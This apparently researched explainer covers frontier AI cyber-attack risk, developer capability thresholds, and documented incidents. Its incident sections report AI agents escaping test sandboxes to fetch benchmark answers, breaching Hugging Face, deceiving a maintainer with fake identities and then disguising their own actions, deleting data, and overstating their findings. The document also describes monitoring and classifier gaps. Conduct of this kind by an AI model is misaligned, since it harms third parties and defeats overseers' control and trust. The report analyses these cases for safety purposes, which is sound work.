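# Preventing frontier AI models from executing autonomous cyberattacks: protocols, thresholds and disclosure

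## What is an autonomous cyberattack by an AI model, and how do developers plan to prevent one?

An autonomous cyberattack is an attack on a computer system in which an AI model, not a person, chooses and carries out most of the steps. The concern centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, when they work as agents that use tools and take many steps towards a goal. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind try to prevent such attacks mainly through safety frameworks, which are published policies on which abilities they test for and what they do when those abilities appear.

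When the first of these policies came out in 2023, attacks of this kind were only a forecast. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, said that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. The first report of one came about five months later.

### Flaws, exploits and hardened targets

Attackers get into a system through a vulnerability, which can be almost any kind of weakness. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, covers weak security procedures and internal controls as well as weak software. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), traces vulnerabilities to software flaws, useful features that an attacker can misuse, and user mistakes. Most of the argument about AI models concerns flaws, which the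 NCSC paper describes as unintended software behaviour caused by poor design or errors in building the software.

An exploit is a working method for using a software flaw to gain access or control. Turning a flaw into an exploit has traditionally taken skills that few people have, so a flaw can sit in a program for years without causing harm.

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maintainers don't know about, so no fix exists. Many writers use the term this way, but NIST's *zero day attack* entry and the UK Government's *GovAssure Cyber Lexicon* use it for the attack or the exploit. Zero-days are valuable because there is no fix. According to the NCSC, a single one could sell for hundreds of thousands of pounds in 2016. Once the flaw becomes public, maintainers can fix it, but attackers also build reusable tools to exploit it, and anyone who has not installed the fix is exposed.

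A hardened target is a system that is well protected and kept up to date. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) quotes a narrow NIST definition of hardening, which covers fixing known vulnerabilities and turning off unneeded services, but prefers a broader one that includes anything that reduces risk. There seems to be no agreed point at which a system counts as hardened. This matters because several developers use the word to define the level of ability at which their strictest measures begin.

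The NCSC divides an intrusion into four stages: the attacker studies the target for weaknesses, gets within reach of one, uses it to gain access, and then carries out the attack's goal, such as stealing data or disrupting a service. Researchers who test AI models often use a more detailed breakdown with seven stages, which the arms company Lockheed Martin developed.

### From advice to the whole operation

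How much an AI model does in a cyberattack varies widely. At the low end, it advises. A person asks about a published flaw or has the model polish an email, and does everything else alone. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and many of the examples it lists are of this kind, such as background research or help with a script.

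In the middle of the range of autonomy, the model does parts of the work while a person directs it and combines the results. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two cases from 2025 that show how widely human involvement can vary at this level. In one, a criminal with little technical skill used a coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month, with people heavily involved in directing the work. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group left 80–90% of the tactical work to AI. If an attack counts as autonomous when AI carries out most of the steps, the second case already qualified, even though people still made the critical decisions.

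In the most autonomous attacks, the model runs the whole operation. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports a case from November 2026 in which, according to Google, no human was in the loop at any stage of the intrusion. People still built and started that system. An attack is autonomous in this sense when the model chooses the steps, even if the motive is entirely human.

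These percentages can mislead because they count steps, and the 10 or 20% left to people may include the decisions on which everything else depends. Counting techniques has a similar limitation. According to Anthropic, which disrupted the Chinese espionage campaign, the attackers used about as many techniques as groups it rates as medium risk, but they differed in having an agent coordinate the stages, which a count of techniques would not have shown.

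Removing the person from an attack matters because skilled attackers are scarce and work slowly. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that cost has kept complex attacks in the hands of well-funded groups, since some stages have always taken months of expert labour, and that a model that does those stages cheaply removes this barrier. They distinguish two kinds of uplift, the term for how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it. Uplift in skill lets more people attempt sophisticated attacks, while uplift in scale and speed lets the same people attempt more of them. They treat autonomous systems as a further source of new threats.

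When Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in early 2025, it solved 11 of 50 security challenges and only one of the 12 hardest. They concluded that the models of the day mostly added speed and scale. A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeated the usual explanation for the absence of fully autonomous attacks, which was that agents lost track of what they were doing over long sequences and could not recover from simple errors. Both judgements fitted the evidence available at the time, but they are now outdated.

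### Two routes to harm

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a statement of 1 September 2026 about a model called Astra, describes two ways a model with strong cyber abilities could cause severe harm. First, a malicious person could use the model to build exploits or attack well-protected systems. Second, the model itself could take an unsanctioned action, one that nobody asked for and that falls outside its assigned task or permissions, even if no malicious person is involved.

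There had already been a real case of the second route that summer. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed an intrusion that it described as "driven, end-to-end, by an autonomous AI agent system". *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026) reports that the agent reached a limited number of internal datasets and several credentials, and that Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models. The agents responsible had been running a cyber ability test connected with OpenAI. Google still called the November case a first, perhaps because the people behind that system meant to break in.

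The Hugging Face case also shows that the two routes can overlap. The testers had asked for offensive work, but nobody had authorised the target.

Each route calls for different defences. Training a model to refuse harmful requests and checking users' identities help when a user asks for something harmful. They do little when a trusted employee sets a legitimate task and the model uses illegitimate means to complete it. For that, OpenAI relies on alignment training, which is meant to keep the model within its authorised scope, and on automated monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions, which can stop a task midway. A criminal outside the company generally has to wait for a model's release or steal it, but a model can take unsanctioned actions during its own development, so safeguards against the second route have to be in place before release. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI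 paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen the surrounding infrastructure.

OpenAI then built a test based on the incident, giving models extremely hard security tasks and checking whether they would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of runs without production safeguards, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but the test simulates one known failure, so it is weaker evidence about how Astra would behave in other situations.

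Early frameworks devoted much less space to the second route. The cybersecurity category in OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) covered "use of the model" to break into or disrupt systems, while the danger of a model escaping its developer's control came under a separate heading, model autonomy. Google DeepMind's first framework also focused its cyber tests on what hostile people could do with a model.

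### Why developers do not simply remove the ability

Cyber skills are dual-use, meaning that they serve both attack and defence. Finding a flaw is the first step to either repairing or exploiting it, and up to that point the two kinds of work can look identical. This was true long before AI. The NCSC noted in 2016 that attackers commonly use tools made for penetration testers, the specialists whom organisations hire to probe their own networks. Testers differ from intruders in having permission, which a model asked for help usually has no reliable way to check.

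AI can also help defenders find flaws in software. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, as well as others they had not planted. Google's Big Sleep agent helped to identify a critical flaw in a widely used database engine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which describes both examples, warns that safeguards strict enough to block every cyber request would hamper defenders.

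One option is to draw the line after the discovery of flaws, as OpenAI did in 2023. It left finding flaws out of its lowest cyber level because it considered building an exploit and using it against a target more harmful than identifying a weakness. That is reasonable, but the gap between finding a flaw and exploiting it is shrinking. Otto reports that after maintainers fixed two flaws in the web programming language PHP on 21 October 2026, hundreds of purported exploits appeared within days. Most did not work and were probably AI-generated. Still, if a fix can prompt so many attempts, even purely defensive work can help attackers, and it matters a great deal how quickly users install the fix.

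### Test, threshold, safeguard, decision

Developers want to keep the ability and prevent the harm, so their frameworks require stricter precautions for more capable models. The developer tests the model and compares the result with a capability threshold, a described level of ability that triggers stricter measures. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, which are any measures that make harm less likely, such as refusals, filters, monitoring or limits on access. Then someone decides whether development or release can go ahead. Much of the value lies in writing the threshold down first, because a company that has just spent heavily on a model is badly placed to decide how much danger is acceptable.

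OpenAI's Astra went through this whole process in 2026. OpenAI combined automated benchmarks with expert assessments, in which the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits. The company concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold, roughly the ability to find and exploit such flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It delayed parts of the development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and tested them with jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help it should refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still failed to refuse about one in twelve, which is a lot when an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI also uses classifiers, separate automated detectors that flag or block harmful activity. It decided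 to release the model but at first to open its most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by defenders.

OpenAI's framework of 18 December 2023 already contained all four links. It graded four kinds of risk, including cybersecurity, as low, medium, high or critical, and gave each model one score before safeguards and another after. After safeguards, a model had to score medium or below to be released and high or below to be developed further. A model with a dangerous raw ability could therefore still be released if safeguards lowered its score enough, and the Astra decision rests on similar reasoning. Testers were to look for the worst case, using versions of the model tuned for misuse with no safeguards in place, and to repeat the tests whenever the effective computing power behind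 a model more than doubled. A new Safety Advisory Group would advise the company's leadership and board. OpenAI called its own thresholds "speculative" and credited other organisations that had published similar documents, called Responsible Scaling Policies.

Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024 with *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), which set out three steps. The first is to identify "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to play a part in severe harm. The second is to test models often enough to get a warning before one reaches such a level, and the third is to apply a mitigation plan when the warning comes. The early warning was a useful addition because strong safeguards take time to build. The plan included protection against theft, since a thief would have no reason to leave the developer's safeguards on.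 The framework covered cybersecurity as one of four areas, and Dragan and colleagues described the severe risks as beyond the capabilities of models at the time.

The same year, governments discussed thresholds at the AI summit in Seoul. One stated goal was to define the point at which the risks from a frontier model would be "severe without appropriate mitigations". A group of companies also signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. Jackson and colleagues found that by January 2026 nobody had published a set of thresholds that everyone accepted. Most of the large developers had written their own for cyberattacks. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk but had not yet specified thresholds for it.

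## Have models already carried out attacks outside a test?

Yes. Criminals and state-backed groups have used AI models to break into real organisations since at least 2025. In the summer of 2026 it also emerged that models under test had broken into real organisations that nobody had meant them to attack. Most of the evidence comes from the companies whose models were involved or from the testers who ran them. Outsiders generally don't have their logs, so it matters how each company or tester reached its conclusions.

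### Two campaigns in 2025

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), a single criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an extortion campaign against 17 organisations, and possibly more, within a month. The victims included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish stolen records and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, occasionally more.

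Claude worked inside the victims' networks, chose which data to take, used stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. But the criminal had given it a written guide to their preferred methods and kept directing the operation. The case is better evidence that one person with a model can now do the work of a team than that a model can run an attack alone. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a classifier for this kind of activity, which suggests its existing detectors were not designed to catch it.

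In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and had to approve the start of each attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final selection of data to take. Claude did most of the work between those decisions.

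Anthropic examined the speed, number and pattern of requests to its own service and estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. At the peak, Claude carried out several operations per second, too fast for a person to have directed each one. Because Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out, Anthropic concluded that it was analysing stolen material rather than drafting text for people to read.

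Anthropic estimated that people did 10–20% of the total effort. It did not publish a formula for this percentage, but it gave two worked examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, the human share in these examples would be between 1% and 14%, so the estimate is not simply a share of hours. It is probably best to treat it as a rough judgement.

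Critics complained that nobody outside Anthropic could check the account. Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise with a report like this, meaning file fingerprints, web domains and network addresses that other defenders can search for in their systems. Anthropic's report has none. The group relied mostly on standard open-source tools, so there may have been few distinctive files to list, but it must have used some servers, which would have had network addresses. The complaint seems fair, but it is more a reason to be cautious about the details than to think the campaign never happened.

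Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings during the operation. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. They presumably did some of that checking outside Claude, where Anthropic can't see it. If so, people did more of the work than the percentage suggests.

### What 2026 added

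Google reported most of the major misuse cases of 2026. In May it said it had disrupted a criminal group's attempt to use AI to exploit a zero-day in another company's product (O'Brien, 2026, *‘It’s here’: Google issues dire warning after catching hackers using AI*). It gave few details about the attackers or the target. The same findings covered state-backed groups, including APT45, a North Korean military group that used AI to test and validate thousands of exploits, and malware that used Google's own Gemini model to operate Android devices without a human operator (Axios, 2026, *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns*).

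A case from September is closer to an autonomous attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The attacker, whom Google suspects of acting for money, had already broken into an organisation's cloud systems before deploying the agents. The agents then fixed technical problems without an operator. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had listed recovering from errors as a weakness of agents.

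In the November case that Otto reported, no human was in the loop at any stage of the intrusion, according to Google, whereas people had approved every major step in GTG-1002's campaign. Google and Anthropic were looking at different attackers with different kinds of access, so the cases are not a measured trend, but they strongly suggest growing autonomy.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the testing incidents, the testers wanted the model to attack something, but only inside an exercise. The most serious incident began with ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI was running it internally in July 2026. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block high-risk cyber activity in its products and had made the models less likely to refuse. The test environment had no direct connection to the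 internet.

From 8 July, agents got out of that environment anyway by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and went to get them so that they could cheat. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) called the models "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 server workers in Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private code repositories. Less than 13 hours after first gaining access, they had administrator-level control of several server clusters. They also used accounts belonging to customers of four other services. In a later technical report, OpenAI attributes most of this to a research model that it had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, repeated some of the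 steps. The research model may have picked up some of these habits during a part of its training when agents had unintended internet access and an improvised way to leave each other messages.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its staff stopped the activity and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but they did not know whose model was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had reached its data. On 19 July an alert went off about agents in OpenAI's research network. On 20 July, nine days after the breach began, investigators found that those agents had collected some of the credentials Hugging Face had reported stolen.

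OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool picked up suspicious activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run and said did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded a shared internal service and made it fail, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They fixed what they had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, but the next day agents reached the internet through a different flaw. OpenAI now says that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The monitoring tool did raise an alert in June, but in a test where models are supposed to hack things, staff did not recognise how serious it was.

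### The UK institute's test

In late July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. The models had to break into the range and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI had disabled the developers' cyber classifiers. It left internet access on so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would.

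AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Agents also sent real people files and messages, some containing malicious code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it said that in several cases alert people, not technical barriers, had narrowly prevented it.

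General security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving AISI's systems on the morning of 28 July, about three days after the first of these actions. Staff began reading the logs within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. Live monitoring of the test might have caught the problem sooner, but AISI had none in place.

The test's design explains part of what happened. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But other agents had all the instructions they needed and still went outside the range. According to a statement by OpenAI (2026) on outside tests of its models, the prompt named the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not, but it did not specify what the agents could do on the open internet. AISI had assumed that models with alignment training would not need to be told. AISI could not say whether, or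 when, the agent had understood that it was dealing with real people.

### One testing company, four developers

The remaining cases all happened in exercises run by Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have described the set-up in most detail. These were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access on.

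One scenario also gave its invented company a name that matched a real web domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm's initial check missed the domain, which was not widely known. Models from several developers ran this scenario, and in a handful of runs they attacked the real site.

Anthropic discovered its cases by going back through old records. OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, starting on 23 July, and within a day it had found three incidents. The models had run without the classifiers and monitoring that protect released versions, although their safety training was still in place. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the details:

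- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It also deleted records.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model went on to enter more of that company's infrastructure.
- An unreleased research model broke into another company's application and stopped when it realised that the target was real.

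When Anthropic contacted the affected organisations, it could reach only two of the three, and neither had noticed anything.

The review had missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

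Meta and Google have published much less, including about which safeguards were off. Meta confirmed in August that a model had gained internet access during one of Irregular's cyber tests and exploited a weakness in another company's systems. It told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective. ComplexDiscovery identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and notes that Meta has not confirmed a press report that the model altered the other company's internal environment.

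Google's case dates from May 2026 and involved three companies. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that Gemini entered real systems while trying to retrieve information from a fictional firm. Irregular told the developers concerned in late July. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that the model reportedly retrieved no information from those systems. In a similar OpenAI case at Irregular, a model exploited a real website that it had mistaken for part of the exercise.

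In July, Anthropic thought that its incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. It had told Claude that there was no internet access, so Claude mistook real systems for part of the test. The company was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September after rerunning the models from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the environment was real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped in the original run kept attacking in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Opus 4.7 did better, attacking much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic now believes that the models tended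 to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue, and were reckless about possible harm.

This seems to weaken Google's position. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports Google's view that the incidents caused no damage and were not misalignment, and that Gemini stopped once it had determined that the companies were real. Anthropic had said much the same about its research model in July. But one case that ended well is weak evidence of what a model would usually do.

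### How the testing incidents compare

| Case | Internet access | Who noticed first | Delay before the tester or developer knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Agents broke out of an isolated environment | Hugging Face | 9 days after the breach began |
| AISI | On deliberately | AISI's general security monitoring | About 3 days |
| Anthropic, first three cases | On by mistake | Anthropic, reviewing old runs | About 3 months for the earliest |
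| Anthropic, fourth case | On by mistake | Anthropic, reviewing more runs | About 7 months |
| Google | On by mistake | Irregular told Google | About 2 months |
| Meta, and OpenAI's case at Irregular | On by mistake | Irregular told OpenAI; Meta has not said | Dates of the runs not public |

The Hugging Face intrusion is the strongest evidence of hacking ability, because the agents found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack on a company's production systems. The cases at Irregular needed only basic techniques. Irregular says that the real domain lacked several common protections and that most frontier models could easily have exploited it. Those cases are better evidence of how models judge their situation, and of careless test design, than of hacking skill.

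AISI's incident stands out because it involved deceiving real people. Anthropic says that Claude never tried to conceal its actions in the four cases the company examined. This offers limited reassurance because the assessment leaves out AISI's test, where the same model, Mythos 5, edited its own activity to look innocent.

Most of these incidents came to light because one discovery happened to lead to another. Hugging Face caught an intruder, which helped OpenAI identify its own agents. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records, and Anthropic alerted Irregular on 27 July. Within days, Irregular was telling other developers. If Hugging Face had missed the break-in, the cases from January, April and May might still be unknown.

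The whole series is hard to explain as a publicity stunt to show off powerful products, a possibility some commentators wondered about, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Hugging Face reported its intrusion before it knew whose model was involved, and AISI has no model to sell.

### Released models, and how often this happens

The testing incidents are poor evidence about the models that most people use. The testers had asked for an attack, which few ordinary users do, and important safeguards were off in every case where the set-up is public. Anthropic later found that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the company's three main incidents. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two of them. OpenAI says that the guardrails on its products would have identified the Hugging Face activity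 as unsafe.

The developers ran these checks themselves, after the event, on attacks they already knew about. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. In the 2025 misuse cases, the normal safeguards on a commercially available Claude also failed to stop the attackers in time. However, it took a determined person to get that far, and none of the cases involves a released model starting an attack during ordinary work.

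The organisations counted different things, so their figures vary widely and can't be combined into one rate. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Irregular puts its figure at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and AISI's was one run in 12. Anthropic's total covers every run in which Claude might have reached the internet, whereas AISI's covers a single hard exercise with internet access.

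Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs in AISI's test included an unsanctioned action, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. Even within this test, the difference is hard to interpret because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. The one Sol run with an unsanctioned action also used something that another developer's agent had left behind.

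Anthropic has since built a simulation of the kind of exercise that went wrong. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic designed the scenario to provoke this behaviour, so the figures are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often they would behave this way in other settings.

The known cases of misuse are a minimum. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, and an attacker who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on private machines may not appear in any AI company's logs. Nobody has published a credible estimate of how many cases are missing.

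## At what level of ability do developers say a model becomes dangerous?

Developers have not agreed on one level. OpenAI has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches High when it can automate attacks on reasonably well-protected systems, and Critical when it can break into many hardened systems with no person involved. Google has a single threshold, based on how much extra harm a model would let people cause. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy has no formal cyber threshold, although the company describes cyber tiers in a separate document written to comply with the law.

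### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The wording OpenAI applied to its Astra model in 2026 comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), under which a model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that currently keep cyber operations from growing. OpenAI says a model could do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

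Critical can also be reached in two ways, and OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that either is enough:

- **Exploits:** equipped with tools, the model can find zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them without human intervention.
- **Strategies:** given only a broad goal, the model can invent new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish.

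At the High threshold, OpenAI mainly worries that automation would multiply familiar kinds of attack and upset the balance between attack and defence. The Critical threshold concerns attacks that use new methods, which OpenAI considers the most serious threat because they are rare and hard to predict. OpenAI also warns that one actor who could exploit all software might cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

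OpenAI does not say how many systems count as "many", what makes a vulnerability "operationally relevant", or how often a model has to succeed. Since "hardened" has no agreed meaning, it is also unclear where the "reasonably" hardened targets of the High level end and the hardened targets of the Critical level begin.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early critique on the forum LessWrong, called OpenAI's High threshold vague and its Critical threshold extremely high. It also argued that models might make human hackers far more productive well before they automate anything, and that a threshold requiring automation would miss this. I think the wording is broader than this criticism assumes, because OpenAI says that a model removes bottlenecks "including by" automating operations, which suggests that there are other ways to qualify. But OpenAI doesn't describe any, so the criticism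 is still partly valid.

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe cyber risks. It released the first model it treated as High in February 2026, and declared Astra Critical less than seven months later.

The Astra decision is also the only example so far of how OpenAI interprets its own upper threshold. The evidence OpenAI published on 1 September was mostly about unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, so it is much more relevant to exploits than to new strategies. It is not obvious that two systems count as "many". OpenAI may have had further evidence, or it may have reasoned that a model able to break into two such difficult targets could break into others.

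OpenAI's plain-language explanation is a little looser than its formal wording. The *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra says the model can exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The formal threshold requires *critical* systems, flaws of all severity levels, and no human intervention. A person who steps in twice during a long operation has intervened without guiding each step. The difference matters little for Astra if it worked alone, but it could matter for a weaker model near the threshold.

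OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It did so with Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model had them.

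The wording may soon change, because OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the Preparedness Framework to reflect what future models can do and the environments they work in. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reports that in late September the company was still working on a framework for its newer training practices.

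### How much harm is severe?

OpenAI's thresholds are meant to identify models that could cause "severe harm". The Preparedness Framework defines this as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it deliberately set a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many lesser harms.

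The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May to explain how it complies with Californian and European rules, uses much lower figures. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The financial figure is less than a hundredth of the one in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI probably adopted the lower figures to meet legal requirements and not because it changed its mind, since it says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

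OpenAI's two definitions of harm are two orders of magnitude apart, but the lower one is attached to practically the same descriptions of ability as the higher one. The governance framework sorts models into three cyber tiers. Tier 3 repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word. Tier 2 repeats the main elements of High and adds that the model gives substantial uplift to small organisations.

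I think OpenAI probably uses the harm figures to decide which kinds of danger to study, and experts then choose an ability that sounds worrying enough. If OpenAI had calculated the ability levels from the amount of harm, I would expect a much weaker model to reach the level for the lower figure. The calculation may exist, or OpenAI may think that any model able to cause a billion dollars of damage could also cause hundreds of billions, but the first explanation is simpler.

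The examples in the tiers help clarify the vague terms. For Tier 2, OpenAI lists some technical novelty in finding and exploiting flaws, campaigns that are either long and stealthy or short and aggressive, and enough consistency to increase the damage or avoid discovery. For Tier 3, it describes a model that directs its own campaigns and adapts to strong defences. A developer could turn "adapts to defences" into a test more easily than "hardened".

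Even Tier 1 includes models that give material technical help to active operations, as long as the methods are already known. One of OpenAI's examples is a coordinated campaign against several organisations, which the 2025 extortion campaign that used Claude against 17 organisations closely resembles. If every victim had paid $500,000, near the top of the range of demands, the criminal would have collected $8.5 million. This figure excludes the victims' other losses, but it gives some idea of how far even a successful criminal campaign can fall below $1 billion, let alone hundreds of billions.

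Other developers don't put a figure on harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to "severe" harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the worst potential harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic deliberately uses this plain meaning and deals with legal definitions in its compliance documents. A cyberattack that cost $1 billion would probably not be catastrophic by that standard.

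### Google's single level

A model reaches Google's threshold, Cyber uplift level 1, when it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google measures this additional harm against a world without generative AI.

Because this baseline is fixed, small improvements from one model to the next count cumulatively toward the threshold. If Google instead compared each model with the tools already on the market, each might add only a little, and a long series of small steps could lead to a very dangerous model without any single step crossing the threshold. OpenAI uses a similar baseline when it decides which kinds of risk to track, asking whether the harm would have been possible with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.

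"Expected harm" normally means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, and this makes Google's wording ambiguous. Suppose that a model raises the yearly chance of a $1 billion attack from 1% to 3%, and that $1 billion counts as severe. The added expected harm is

(0.03 − 0.01) × $1 billion = $20 million.

The model has reached the level on one reading, because a severe event has become three times as likely, but not on another, because $20 million is far below a severe amount. Google probably means something closer to the first, but the text is ambiguous, and an outsider could not do the calculation without a figure for "severe".

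Version 3.1, published in April 2026, also introduced a lower kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is significant but not severe. Google has set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for models that can understand their situation and evade basic oversight. It has not set one for cyber, although it says it may add more. A model that made ordinary ransomware much more common might therefore cross no Google threshold as long as the total harm stayed below "severe".

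Google's early warnings do not fill this gap, because the alert thresholds that trigger them are set slightly below the critical levels to give advance notice of the same harm, not a smaller one.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a team member at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomed the tracked levels but criticised Google for not explaining how significant harm differs from severe harm. The criticism was about weapons, but it applies at least as strongly to cyber, where the word "severe" is the framework's only distinction between a model that needs extra safeguards and one that does not.

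Google's cyber threshold also leaves a gap for attacks that a model carries out on its own, because it is listed under misuse and "uplift" assumes that the model is helping a person. When Gemini entered three real companies' systems during a test in May 2026, it wasn't helping anyone to attack them. Behaviour like that fits better under the tracked level for situational awareness and stealth, which covers models that could significantly undermine human control. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, regardless of whether a person directs it, so they cover both a criminal's attack and a model's unsanctioned action. OpenAI also points out that a High model able to act alone for long periods might get past the company's own sandboxes and monitoring, which would make every other risk harder to track.

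### Anthropic and the remaining developers

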